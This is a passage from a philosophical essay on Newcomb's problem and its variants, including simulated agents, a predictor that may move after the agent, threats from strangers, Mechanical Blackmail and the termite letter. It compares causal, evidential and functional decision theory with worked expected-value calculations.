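and the real agent's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − x). These are highest at x = 0.999833, where they come to $1,000,000.08.

Randomizing gains her eight cents on average over always taking one box. If only one simulated agent takes both boxes, the other two outvote her and the million is still there, so a very small chance of two-boxing barely lowers her chance of getting the million and sometimes brings in the extra $1,000. Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who must always make the same choice.

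The agent can reach the same x by causal reasoning from the inside. She has a 1/4 chance of being real. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulated agents disagree, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

(3/4) × 2x(1 − x) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000,

which is zero at x = 0.999833. Neal adds that this solution is stable. If she considers a slightly higher x, two-boxing looks better, and if she considers a slightly lower one, one-boxing does.

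There is a second stable solution that he doesn't discuss. The same expression is negative whenever x is below about 0.000167. An agent who starts out almost certain to take both boxes will expect the other agents to do so too. She will then conclude that one more vote for one-boxing would change nothing, and take both boxes, winning $1,000. CDT allows this policy as well as the one worth a million. The theorem of Cooper and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that the best policy is among those CDT allows. With a single simulation the problem doesn't arise, because one-boxing is better by $499,500 whatever the agent expects the other one to do.

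### Doubt about whether the predictor moves first

Another of Aaronson's commenters thought a perfect record suggested a simpler explanation than simulation. Perhaps the predictor can change the contents of the box after seeing the choice, as a stage magician might. The agent's choice would then affect the contents by ordinary causation, whatever she believes about consciousness.

In *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, Bostrom (2001) leaves the agent unsure whether the predictor moves before or after she does. Either it has already filled the box or left it empty, based on a forecast of her choice, or it will watch her choose and put the million in only if she takes one box. It moves first about half the time. A "Metapredictor" with an excellent record of forecasting both of them tells the agent that either she will take both boxes and the predictor will move after her, or she will take one box and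 the predictor has already moved.

EDT recommends one-boxing, because that choice indicates that the predictor has already made its forecast and almost certainly filled the opaque box. Two-boxing indicates that the predictor will see the agent take both boxes and leave the opaque one empty. Bostrom argues that under CDT, any preliminary decision undermines itself. If the agent expects to take both boxes, she should think that her choice will determine what is in the opaque box, which is a reason to take only that one. If she expects to take one, she should think that the contents are already fixed, which is a reason to take both.

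The regress may be less serious than it looks. Let d be the agent's credence that the predictor moves after her. If it does, one-boxing gets her $999,000 more than two-boxing, and if it doesn't, $1,000 less. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing if d × m > k, that is, if d > 0.001. An agent who fully trusts the Metapredictor and expects to one-box with probability x should set d at 1 − x. The two acts then have equal expected value when x = 0.999. If she can remain slightly undecided, she can settle at that probability, almost certain to one-box.

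Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, bases a solution on this doubt. In his model, the predictor first fills the box or leaves it empty. The agent then chooses without seeing the contents, and she believes that with probability d the predictor can observe her choice and revise them. The predictor wants only to be right. Working backwards from the last step, Weber finds that a predictor that can revise the contents will make them match her choice, so a risk-neutral agent takes one box if d is at least k/m, which is again 0.001. If the predictor knows her d, it can work this out and fill the box correctly at the start. It is then always right, without simulating anyone or having any record.

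Attitudes to risk complicate this, because the agent's threshold then depends on what is already in the box. If she is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of her winnings, she one-boxes when d is above about 0.0005 if the box is full, but only when d is above about 0.032 if it is empty. Between these values either prediction would come true, and in Weber's solution the predictor puts the million in. If she is risk-seeking, with utility equal to the square of her winnings, then for d between 0.000001 and about 0.002 she would one-box if the box were empty and two-box if it were full. The predictor then can't be sure of being right, whether or not it puts the million in.

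Weber also considers a predictor that doesn't know the agent's d. If the values of d in the population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 99.9% of agents are above the threshold, so a predictor that always puts the million in will be right 99.9% of the time. He presents this as agreeing with the usual story, but such a predictor makes the same initial forecast for everyone, which is the kind of case Levi objected to.

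Weber's model shows how small a doubt about the set-up would make one-boxing reasonable for a follower of CDT. Some people who favour one box may not believe that the predictor has finished. The model doesn't settle what to do when the agent is certain that nobody can touch the boxes after the prediction. In that case d is zero, and Weber's solution is to take both.

An event in the interval that the predictor missed, such as a phone call, can convince the agent that she is real rather than a simulation. It does not lower d, because a predictor that fills the box after the choice can see what she took, whatever made her take it. To lower d, she would need evidence about the box itself, such as testimony from a trustworthy witness who had watched it since before she came in.

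## Threats from a third party after the boxes are filled

Unlike a phone call, a threat changes the agent's payoffs, and it may also end the correlation between the prediction and her choice.

Suppose a stranger walks in after the predictor has filled the boxes and threatens the agent with some harm. He has no connection with the predictor and would have threatened anyone he found there, unlike a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to give in. Let L be the most she would pay, in dollars, to avoid the harm. In the take-both threat, he will harm her unless she takes both boxes, and in the leave-the-thousand threat, he will harm her unless she leaves the thousand.

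No philosopher seems to have published this case. The verdicts here come from applying each theory's rule to it, and the theories' defenders might dispute some of them. The case is also not quite Newcomb's problem on Neal's definition, which requires that participants care only about the money they end up with. The closest substitute is to put a dollar figure on the harm, so that the agent can think of the threat as a fine. If she suspects that the stranger is bluffing, L is the harm multiplied by the chance that he means it, so a 10% chance of a $1,000,000 harm counts as $100,000.

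### The take-both threat

The payoffs under the take-both threat are:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 − L | −L |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 + L in both columns. CDT recommended it before the stranger arrived and still does, by a larger margin.

For EDT, one-boxing is worth am − L and two-boxing is worth bm + k, where a and b are again the probabilities that the predictor expected one-boxing, given each act. The gap a − b is p(2R − 1) for an event that the predictor may have missed, with p as the agent's credence that it foresaw the event. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing if

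p(2R − 1)m > k + L.

With R = 0.99, the left-hand side can't exceed $980,000, so even a threat that the predictor certainly foresaw changes EDT's recommendation once L reaches $979,000. For smaller threats, the answer depends on p:

| Harm L | EDT recommends one-boxing if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00102 |
| $10,000 | 0.0112 |
| $100,000 | 0.103 |
| $500,000 | 0.511 |
| $979,000 or more | (never) |

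Suppose L = $100,000. If the agent is sure that the predictor foresaw the threat, one-boxing is worth $890,000 to her and two-boxing $11,000, so EDT recommends defying the stranger. If instead p is 0.05, and there is a 50% chance that a predictor that missed the threat put the million in, one-boxing is worth $424,500 and two-boxing $476,500, so EDT recommends obeying him.

Without a threat, EDT recommended two-boxing only to an agent who was more than 99.89% sure that the predictor had missed the event. With a $100,000 threat, about 90% is enough. An agent might well be that sure that the predictor had missed a stranger who has just wandered in.

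Only the difference between the two acts matters, so a $100,000 take-both threat has the same effect as raising the visible prize from $1,000 to $101,000. The large prize is then less than ten times the small one, and the predictor's accuracy starts to matter. In Neal's example with two groups, R = 0.77. At that accuracy, a threat that the predictor certainly foresaw needs to reach only $539,000 to change EDT's recommendation, and the threshold for a $100,000 threat rises from 0.103 to 0.187.

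### Two doubts about the thresholds

Like the threshold for the phone call, these assume that the agent knows what she was about to do when she was interrupted. If she has no idea, defying the stranger would be informative, because hardly anyone disposed to take both boxes would accept an injury to take only one.

For example, suppose the predictor did not foresee the threat but can read dispositions with 99% accuracy, and half of all agents are disposed to one-box. A fifth of these one-boxers defy the stranger, and everyone else complies. Then a is 0.99 and b is about 0.446. The difference between them is worth about $544,000, so EDT recommends defying a $100,000 threat even to an agent who knows that the predictor did not foresee it. She would be accepting an injury to get good news about her inclination before the threat. A two-boxer will find this as wild as Nozick found giving up scholarship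 because of a gene. A defender of EDT can reply that an agent who has been thinking about the boxes for a while usually knows which way she was leaning, in which case she would learn nothing new about it by accepting the injury.

The other doubt concerns R. The formula uses the same accuracy for agents who defy the stranger as for agents who comply, which is implausible when the threat is severe. If nearly everyone would comply, a predictor that foresaw the threat could be right nearly every time by predicting that everyone would comply. This is Levi's difficulty again, and EDT then recommends complying at any L. For EDT to recommend defiance, the predictor must have foreseen the threat and also be able to recognise some of the people who would defy it, though it needn't be good at this. If b is 0.01 and L is $100,000, a has to exceed only 0.111, so a predictor that recognised one defiant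 agent in eight would be good enough.

### Is defying the stranger plausible?

An agent who one-boxes in the standard problem gives up $1,000 that she never had, but if she defies a $100,000 threat meant to make her take both boxes, she brings a real injury on herself. In return she gets only better evidence about a box that was filled before the stranger arrived. Some people who favour one box in the standard problem would probably balk at this.

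Defenders of one-boxing often make the opposite change to the stakes. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) quotes a case of MacAskill's in which the transparent box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children. Ahmed and MacAskill are both inclined to one-box in this case. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky imagines that the agent's daughter has a disease with a 90% chance of killing her. The transparent box contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may contain one with a 95% chance. He asks whether the agent would still be content with the "reasonable" choice.

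If people one-box for the children and two-box to avoid a broken leg, their intuitions don't fit CDT, for which the size of the large prize is irrelevant. They don't fit EDT very well either if the predictor is 99% accurate and certainly foresaw the threat, because EDT then recommends defiance until the harm is nearly as large as the prize. One possible explanation is that people are unsure which theory is right and give some weight to both. Suppose an agent has credence e in EDT and 1 − e in CDT, weights each theory's margin by her credence in it, and knows that the predictor foresaw the threat. She would one-box if

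e(2R − 1)m > k + L,

which is the earlier condition with e in place of p. In the standard problem, a credence in EDT of about 0.001 would be enough for her to take one box, but with a $100,000 threat it would have to be above 0.103. This assumes that a dollar of expected value means the same in both theories, which is debatable. Still, it would explain why the price of one-boxing affects people who aren't consciously following either rule.

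### The leave-the-thousand threat

Under this threat, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, as in the standard problem, but taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 − L or $1,000 − L. If L is more than $1,000, one-boxing is better whatever the opaque box contains, and CDT recommends it.

A follower of CDT who leaves the thousand since the stranger would otherwise do $5,000 of damage to her car has conceded nothing to one-boxers, because she would leave it even if she were certain that the opaque box was empty.

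EDT recommends one-boxing if p(2R − 1)m > k − L. If L is above $1,000, the right-hand side is negative, and EDT recommends one-boxing even to an agent who is certain that the predictor didn't foresee the threat. A smaller threat only lowers the value that p has to exceed, which is about 0.0004 when L = $600. FDT also recommends leaving the thousand if L is above $1,000, so all three theories agree in that case. If the predictor did foresee the threat, though, the threat can make a large difference to what the agent finds in the opaque box.

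### What agents receive if they comply

Suppose that everyone does what the stranger demands, and that the predictor is right about whatever it modelled. If it foresaw the threat, it predicted that the agent would comply. Otherwise, it predicted the choice she was disposed to make without the threat.

| Threat | Foreseen? | Agent disposed to one-box | Agent disposed to two-box |
|---|---|---|---|
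| Take both | No | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Yes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Leave the thousand | No | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Leave the thousand | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A two-boxer might point out that in each case of an unforeseen threat, the two agents perform the same act but end up $1,000,000 apart. She may conclude that the predictor pays people for their dispositions, not their acts, and that the wealth of one-boxers is therefore no reason to one-box.

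James Joyce made a similar point in a dialogue that Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel, a two-boxer, admits to the one-boxer Irene that she wishes she were Irene's type, but says she wants Irene's options and isn't endorsing her choice. Yudkowsky objects that the predictor rewards the choice it expects, however the agent arrives at it, so Rachel envies only Irene's choice. He thinks a rational agent never has to envy someone's mere choice, because she could make the same one. He contrasts this with a being that rewards people for having a particular gene, since it would make sense to envy those people.

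Joyce's description fits exactly when the predictor does not foresee a threat meant to make the agent take both boxes. With L = $100,000, the richer agent could have $1,001,000 by complying or $900,000 by defying the stranger. The poorer agent could have $1,000 by complying or lose $100,000 by defying. Both complied, so the poorer agent has no different act to envy, and following Yudkowsky's advice to do the act one envies would not change her choice.

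A one-boxer will answer that the stranger has broken the link between one-boxing and a full box. That link is supposed to hold because the predictor foresees the choice, and here the predictor didn't foresee the agents' acts. EDT and FDT already recommend complying with a $100,000 threat when the agent knows that the predictor didn't foresee it and knows her own disposition. This answer seems right. The unforeseen threats do show that the act itself never puts the million in the box, but most one-boxers already accept that.

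The foreseen threats also count against the two-boxer's conclusion as she stated it. Once the predictor has taken the threat into account, agents with opposite dispositions receive the same amount, so it isn't paying for what they would have done without interference. She could say instead that the predictor pays for a disposition to respond in a certain way to the circumstances it foresaw. That claim fits every case in the table, but the disposition and the act now differ only when the predictor makes a mistake, which returns the two sides to their original disagreement.

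The table also omits anyone who defies the stranger. Suppose the stranger threatens to injure anyone who doesn't take both boxes, and the injury would be as bad as losing $100,000. Suppose also that the predictor foresaw the threat and knows who will resist it. Those who resist leave with $1,000,000 and an injury, an outcome equivalent to $900,000, while those who comply leave with $1,000. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument therefore applies to people who gave in, just as it applies to two-boxers in the standard problem. A follower of CDT who gave in would reply that her box was already empty, so defiance would have left her with an injury and no money.

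### FDT's advice in each case

If the predictor missed the take-both threat, FDT recommends complying. An agent who follows FDT would have taken one box without the threat, so she leaves with $1,001,000. If the predictor modelled her response to the threat, FDT recommends defiance as long as L is below $979,000, for the same reason that it recommends one box in the standard problem. With L = $100,000 she leaves with $900,000, while agents who comply receive $1,000. Whether or not the predictor foresaw it, she gives in to a leave-the-thousand threat of more than $1,000 and receives the million.

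She usually won't know whether the predictor modelled her response to the threat, so she needs the same threshold as EDT. If L is $100,000 and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it did, she defies the stranger. If the predictor didn't foresee the stranger, defying him costs her $101,000.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that FDT recommends letting one's secret come out in a blackmail case, but that recommendation depends on a blackmailer who anticipates how his victim will respond. The stranger threatens everyone he meets, so a reputation for never giving in wouldn't have kept him away, and FDT lacks that reason to refuse him.

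### Threats as unintended commitment devices

In the table, the agent disposed to two-box gains $999,000 from a leave-the-thousand threat that the predictor foresaw. Without the stranger, she would have taken both boxes and left with $1,000. His threat, meant to deprive her of that $1,000, makes her take only one box. Because the predictor foresaw this, she leaves with $1,000,000.

An agent could also commit herself before the prediction by what Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne call "binding". As Schwarz explains it, she would in effect turn her later self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. The stranger's threat also leads her to take one box, but it leaves the decision to her. She thinks it over, follows CDT and takes one box, because even a threatened harm as bad as losing $1,001 outweighs the extra $1,000 she would get by taking both.

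Suppose an agent who follows CDT learns of the stranger before the predictor examines her. With R = 0.99, she can expect $11,000 if nobody threatens her. If the stranger will threaten her and the predictor takes that into account, she can expect $990,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 in advance to make sure he comes. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, his threat can only cost her the visible $1,000, so she would pay nearly that much to make him go away.

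This change of mind could ruin the arrangement. If the predictor knows that the stranger would accept $500 to leave, it will expect her to pay him and take both boxes. The opaque box will then be empty, and she will go home with $500, half of what she would have had if he had never come. The stranger is therefore useful to her only if the predictor foresees his threat and he cannot be bribed.

A take-both threat can act as a commitment to two-boxing. If the predictor expects the threat to work, a compliant agent who was disposed to one-box loses $999,000, while one who was already disposed to two-box loses nothing. Before the examination, CDT would recommend that an agent become someone who defies a $100,000 threat, because this would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $890,000. But once the boxes have been filled, CDT recommends giving in to the stranger.

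### Does a gun remove an option or raise its price?

If the stranger points a gun at the agent and tells her to take both boxes, she may no longer have the option of taking only one. Ahmed suggests that persuading someone not to buy a thing, or raising its price modestly, doesn't deny him the opportunity to buy it, but raising the price steeply enough does. Ahmed's example of a steep enough rise is pointing a gun at the buyer's head. On this view, a threat can remove an option even when nobody physically forces the agent's choice.

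EDT and CDT can both count the threat as an expected loss, L. Suppose she values her own death as a loss of $10,000,000. If she is certain that he will shoot if she defies him, L is $10,000,000 and both theories recommend complying, whatever she thinks of the predictor. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance that he will, L is $100,000, and EDT recommends defying him if p is above 0.103. As the chance she assigns to his shooting rises between these cases, one-boxing gets worse compared with two-boxing, but it never stops being an option.

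If L is high enough, the agent takes both boxes under either description, so the recommendation doesn't depend on which one is right. It does depend on this when L is $100,000. If the stranger has removed the option of taking one box, EDT can only recommend complying. That seems wrong, because many people would accept $100,000 worth of harm for a good chance at a million, so the option must still be available. Whether a threatened harm is severe enough to remove an option should therefore depend on what the option offers, since the same harm would surely remove an option that offered only a stick of gum.

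Ahmed also argues that someone can remove an opportunity without making anything physically impossible. He compares two men behind locked doors. The first door has a steel padlock, and the man has no key. The second has a combination lock with 100 million settings, and the man doesn't know the combination. The second man might guess it, but nobody would seriously say that he has an opportunity to leave. A gun may make one-boxing just as improbable, but for a different reason. The man with the combination lock will almost certainly fail if he tries to leave, whereas the agent at gunpoint would succeed in taking one box if she tried, but is very unlikely to try.

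Ahmed distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. You have a C-opportunity to do something if one of your options would achieve it, holding fixed everything that your choice doesn't cause. You lose an F-opportunity, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, when someone else controls the situation so that you will never do the thing. In Ahmed's example, a state detects and severely punishes all crime. His neighbour owns a gun and would succeed if he chose to shoot Ahmed, so the neighbour has a C-opportunity to do so. But the state keeps him from choosing to, so he has no F-opportunity. By the same reasoning, the agent at gunpoint has a C-opportunity to one-box but no F-opportunity.

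This affects whether a two-boxer can excuse ending up poorer. Two-boxers often answer the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument with what Ahmed calls the opportunity defence, that they never had the chance to get the million. Ahmed thinks this shows only that they lacked a C-opportunity, because the box was already empty when they chose. He argues that in at least one version of the problem, a two-boxer without a C-opportunity to get the million may still have an F-opportunity, since she can take one box and the set-up ensures that anyone who does so gets the million.

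Now suppose the predictor foresaw the gun and left the box empty. The agent complies and leaves with $1,000. She had no C-opportunity to get the million, and she can also say that the stranger took away her F-opportunity to one-box, so she has a better excuse than an ordinary two-boxer. No one can press the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against her either, since the people who refused to comply are dead. If the stranger had threatened her with only $100,000 worth of harm, and the predictor could recognise people who would defy the stranger, she would have only the ordinary two-boxer's excuse. She could have taken one box and suffered a harm that the million would easily have covered.

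## Threats whose sending depends on a prediction

The stranger would have threatened anyone he found beside the boxes. A more careful blackmailer first predicts who would give in and threatens only those people. An agent who receives a threat from him can therefore infer that he expected her to give in.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein described a pure case of this kind in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue for FDT. A blackmailer holds information that incriminates both herself and the agent, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She wants the money but doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent would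 pay. She is a perfect predictor. The order of events is:

forecast → program starts, or doesn't → letter arrives → agent pays or refuses

The program sends the letter automatically, so an agent who receives it knows that the program is running. Paying will cost her $1,000 and refusing will cost her $1,000,000. CDT recommends paying because only payment stops the program. EDT also recommends paying, because she already knows the forecast from the letter and refusing would now be evidence that she will lose $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so followers of both theories receive the letter and lose $1,000.

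FDT treats the agent's response to the letter as an output of her decision procedure, which the blackmailer has already worked out. The program starts only if the output is "pay", and she then loses $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, so the program never starts and she loses nothing. Followers of CDT and EDT can see this advantage before the forecast, and would then pay up to $1,000 for a device that bound them to refuse.

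### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

With a perfect predictor, refusing costs nothing because the threat never comes. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. A policy of refusing then loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average, while paying loses $1,000. FDT still recommends refusing, even to an agent who has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares add that FDT would recommend paying at an error rate of 0.011%. This must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.

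More generally, let L be the harm, D the demand, h the chance that the blackmailer threatens someone who would pay, and e the chance that she threatens someone who would refuse. The expected losses before anyone receives a letter are:

Policy of paying: h × D

Policy of refusing: e × L

Refusing is the better policy if e/h < D/L, which is 0.001 here. If the blackmailer is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse, then h = R and e = 1 − R, so refusing is better only if R exceeds L/(L + D), or about 0.999.

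| Accuracy R | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.9999 | $999.90 | $100 |
| 0.999 | $999 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990 | $10,000 |

So at R = 0.99, FDT recommends paying the blackmailer. In Newcomb's problem with the same sums, FDT recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 0.5005. A one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, whereas someone who refuses blackmail saves $1,000 and accepts some risk of losing $1,000,000. A larger demand lowers the accuracy needed to justify refusing. If the blackmailer asked for $100,000, FDT would recommend refusing at any accuracy above 0.909.

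*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a forum post defending FDT, quotes a commenter who claims a trivial calculation shows that winning agents don't give in to blackmail. The calculation is easy, but the answer depends on R, and few real blackmailers could keep their errors below one refuser in a thousand.

Once an agent has received the letter, she loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, however accurate the blackmailer is.

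### A blackmailer who ignores the forecast

Now suppose that the blackmailer predicts perfectly, but with probability g she is reckless and threatens the agent whatever she predicts. A policy of paying still loses $1,000, and a policy of refusing loses g × $1,000,000 on average. FDT recommends paying if g is above 0.001, so it recommends refusing only if the agent is at least 99.9% sure in advance that the blackmailer isn't reckless. If the agent knows that the blackmailer is reckless, refusing can't prevent the threat, and all three theories recommend paying.

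In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 whenever a victim refused, so threatening everyone is profitable only if more than 99.9% of victims pay. A blackmailer whose forecasts are 99% accurate does better by threatening only those she expects to pay, but she still profits only if more than about 91% of her possible victims would pay. Indiscriminate threats should therefore come mostly from people who have nothing to lose by publication. A reputation for refusing might help against such people, but a disposition to refuse that they don't know about does not.

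### The termite letter

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases against EDT. They call it XOR Blackmail, after the logician's term for "one or the other but not both". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

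- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter states this rule. If the predictor is never wrong, the possible outcomes are:

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Agent would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

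Suppose the agent receives a letter. If she pays, she can be sure that her house has no termites, and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure that it is infested. EDT therefore recommends paying, while CDT recommends refusing because her choice cannot affect whether there are termites, and paying would leave her $1,000 poorer in either case.

FDT also recommends refusing, but Yudkowsky and Soares stress that its reason is different. A CDT agent imagines that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and still have had termites, which would make the predictor wrong. An FDT agent imagines that if her procedure had recommended paying, she wouldn't have received the letter. Her choice affects whether the letter comes to an infested house or a sound one, but not how likely her house is to be infested.

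Let q be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. A policy of refusing loses q × $1,000,000 on average. A policy of paying loses that amount plus (1 − q) × $1,000, because the predictor collects from every payer whose house is sound. If q is 0.01, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $10,990.

### Why the letter isn't a threat

In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this case blackmail, and in his version of the letter the predictor says it didn't put the termites there. It doesn't offer to remove them either. Suppose the agent sends the money and her bank loses it. In Mechanical Blackmail, the program would then publish her secret, but in the termite case the lost payment would make no difference to the condition of her house.

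The letter gives information about both the house and her response, and the predictor has chosen when to send it so that paying goes with good news about the house. Followers of CDT pay the blackmailer but not the predictor because they pay to prevent harm, and paying the predictor prevents none. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who can predict a follower of EDT well enough can reliably take her money by sending her carefully constructed good news.

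It also explains why the predictor's accuracy matters so little. If the predictor forecasts her response correctly with probability 0.99 and q is still 0.01, an agent who pays on receiving the letter should put the probability of termites at about 0.0001, and one who refuses should put it at 0.5. The expected loss is then $1,102 from paying and $500,000 from refusing, so EDT still recommends paying, as it does for any accuracy R above about 0.513. But the policy of refusing is cheaper at every accuracy, because someone who never pays loses only what the termites cost her. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing was the better policy only if the blackmailer predicted almost perfectly.

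Soares and Levinstein hold that the "tickle defence", the reply about cravings that EDT's defenders make in the smoking case, does not work against the termite letter. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, likewise claims that no such modification of EDT avoids paying. Both are right if the predictor is infallible, because refusing would then prove that the house has termites, however well the agent knows her own inclinations.

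The claim is harder to defend if the predictor can make mistakes. Suppose it bases its prediction only on her disposition, which she knows. Her disposition then screens off her act from the state of the house, so refusing at the last minute would give her no new evidence about the house, and EDT would recommend keeping the $1,000. This reply fails only if the predictor can also foresee departures from her known disposition, and defenders of EDT could fairly ask how it does that.

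### "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table"

Few people other than committed defenders of EDT would pay for good news about termites, but refusing to pay a blackmailer is much more controversial. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz imagines an agent who would be ruined if an indiscretion became public, and a blackmailer who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer's predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible, and the agent is certain that she will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone in future. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz objects that this agent has already received one. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, and he thinks it would be insane not to pay.

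The small demand makes the example vivid, but it also means that FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer very rarely threatens people who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she must threaten fewer than one in a million of them. If she makes mistakes more often than that, FDT recommends paying, as Schwarz does. If she makes them less often, his objection still applies to the rare refuser she threatens.

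Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that agents who follow FDT do better, but Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Over a lifetime, people known to refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. One of his readers points out that threats to followers of FDT are impossible if the blackmailer is infallible and rare otherwise. Schwarz grants that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average, but he prefers to test a theory by its results across decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them.

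He also finds FDT's evaluation of refusal odd. If the blackmailer predicts well enough, FDT recommends refusing because of what happens in situations where the agent never gets a letter and so never refuses anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares expected people to find this odd. They answer that an agent who follows CDT also has to imagine the impossible, because she compares several acts even though in a deterministic world she can perform only one. This is a fair reply to the charge that FDT's reasoning is incoherent. It is a weaker reply to Schwarz, because an agent who follows CDT imagines only things that she hasn't yet observed to be false, while an agent who follows FDT has to give weight to a world without the letter while she is reading it.

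### Could the agent be part of the forecast?

One of Schwarz's readers passed on to him another reply, from a forum user called dxu. dxu suggested that the person contemplating the letter might be a hypothetical version of the agent, whose response the blackmailer is working out. If she would refuse, she is almost certainly hypothetical, because the real agent would never have received a letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

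If the blackmailer forecasts by running a conscious simulation, as in Neal's argument for one-boxing, he can't be so sure. Suppose that the simulation is perfect and that the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. If she expects both of them to refuse, she can infer from the letter that she is simulated, and CDT recommends refusing so that the program never starts. If she expects both of them to pay, she is equally likely to be simulated or real. Refusing would then save the real agent $1,000 if she is simulated and cost an extra $999,000 if she is real, so CDT recommends paying. In each case, CDT recommends what she already expected to do. The simulation argument therefore lets a follower of CDT refuse but gives her no reason to start refusing if she expects to pay. In Newcomb's problem, with a single simulation, the argument recommended one-boxing whatever she expected.

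### Judging the act or the disposition

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill turns the complaint about known costs into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. His main example involves a bomb in one of two boxes, but the principle also requires the agent to pay when she receives the blackmail letter, because she knows that the program is running and what each response will cost.

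He doesn't deny that it can be good to be someone who refuses. He proposes applying CDT to dispositions as well as to acts. The right act is then to pay, but if others can tell what sort of person one is, it may be best to be someone who wouldn't. He sees no contradiction, because one verdict is about the act and the other is about the disposition. He thinks FDT is wrong to judge the act by the best procedure to have.

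Abram Demski replied in the comments that a description of a decision problem should say how agents come to face it. He would judge a policy by its expected results, using the probabilities the agent had before she learned what she now knows. In the blackmail case, those probabilities cover the occasions when the blackmailer correctly predicts that an agent will refuse and does nothing. On this view, an agent who follows the rule, refuses and loses $1,000,000 has been unlucky, like someone who loses a favourable bet.

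Demski's standard is clear once the earlier probabilities are chosen, but it isn't obvious which ones to use. An agent might have learned last week that 2 in 1,000 blackmailers are reckless. She should pay if she takes that into account, but perhaps she should refuse if she goes back to what she believed before last week. FDT would let her treat the number of reckless blackmailers as settled, because it doesn't depend on her decision procedure, but not the letter's arrival, which does. FDT still lacks the general account of dependence it would need to make this distinction in every case.

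*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post from July 2026, describes the debate as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions. It proposes treating theories like FDT as theories of commitment. In Mechanical Blackmail this would remove much of the disagreement, since all three theories recommend a binding commitment to refuse if someone offers it cheaply before the forecast. The remaining disagreement is about an agent who made no commitment. Under FDT, she should act as she would have committed herself to act, while MacAskill and Schwarz think that a commitment she never made gives her no reason to lose $999,000 more than she has to.

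Schwarz suggests a different way to get the benefits of refusing, which is compatible with CDT. If an agent is proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to submitting, CDT recommends that she refuse, and a good predictor won't threaten her. In Mechanical Blackmail, her pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to her. That much pride would also make her refuse a blackmailer who is only 99% accurate, whereas an agent who follows FDT and cares only about money would pay. Schwarz nevertheless thinks that followers of CDT who care about more than money would do well in a world like ours.

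### Must a one-boxer refuse blackmail?

Schwarz's proud agent refuses blackmail but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so refusing blackmail doesn't commit anyone to one-boxing. A one-boxer may still pay a blackmailer, depending on their reason for taking one box. EDT, for example, recommends both one-boxing and paying.

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument compares how well different people do, and its conclusion depends on who is in the comparison. Suppose the predictors are nearly perfect. Refusers do better on average among everyone the blackmailer might have threatened, but payers do better by $999,000 among those who received a letter. In the termite case, refusers also do better among all householders, while payers do better among those who got the letter.

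In the standard Newcomb problem, these two comparisons give the same answer, because the agents learn nothing in the interval that would separate some of them from the rest. Two-boxers make a third comparison, between people whose boxes have the same contents. Applying each comparison to the three cases gives:

| People compared | Newcomb's problem | Mechanical Blackmail | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
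| Everyone who might face the choice | One-box | Refuse | Refuse |
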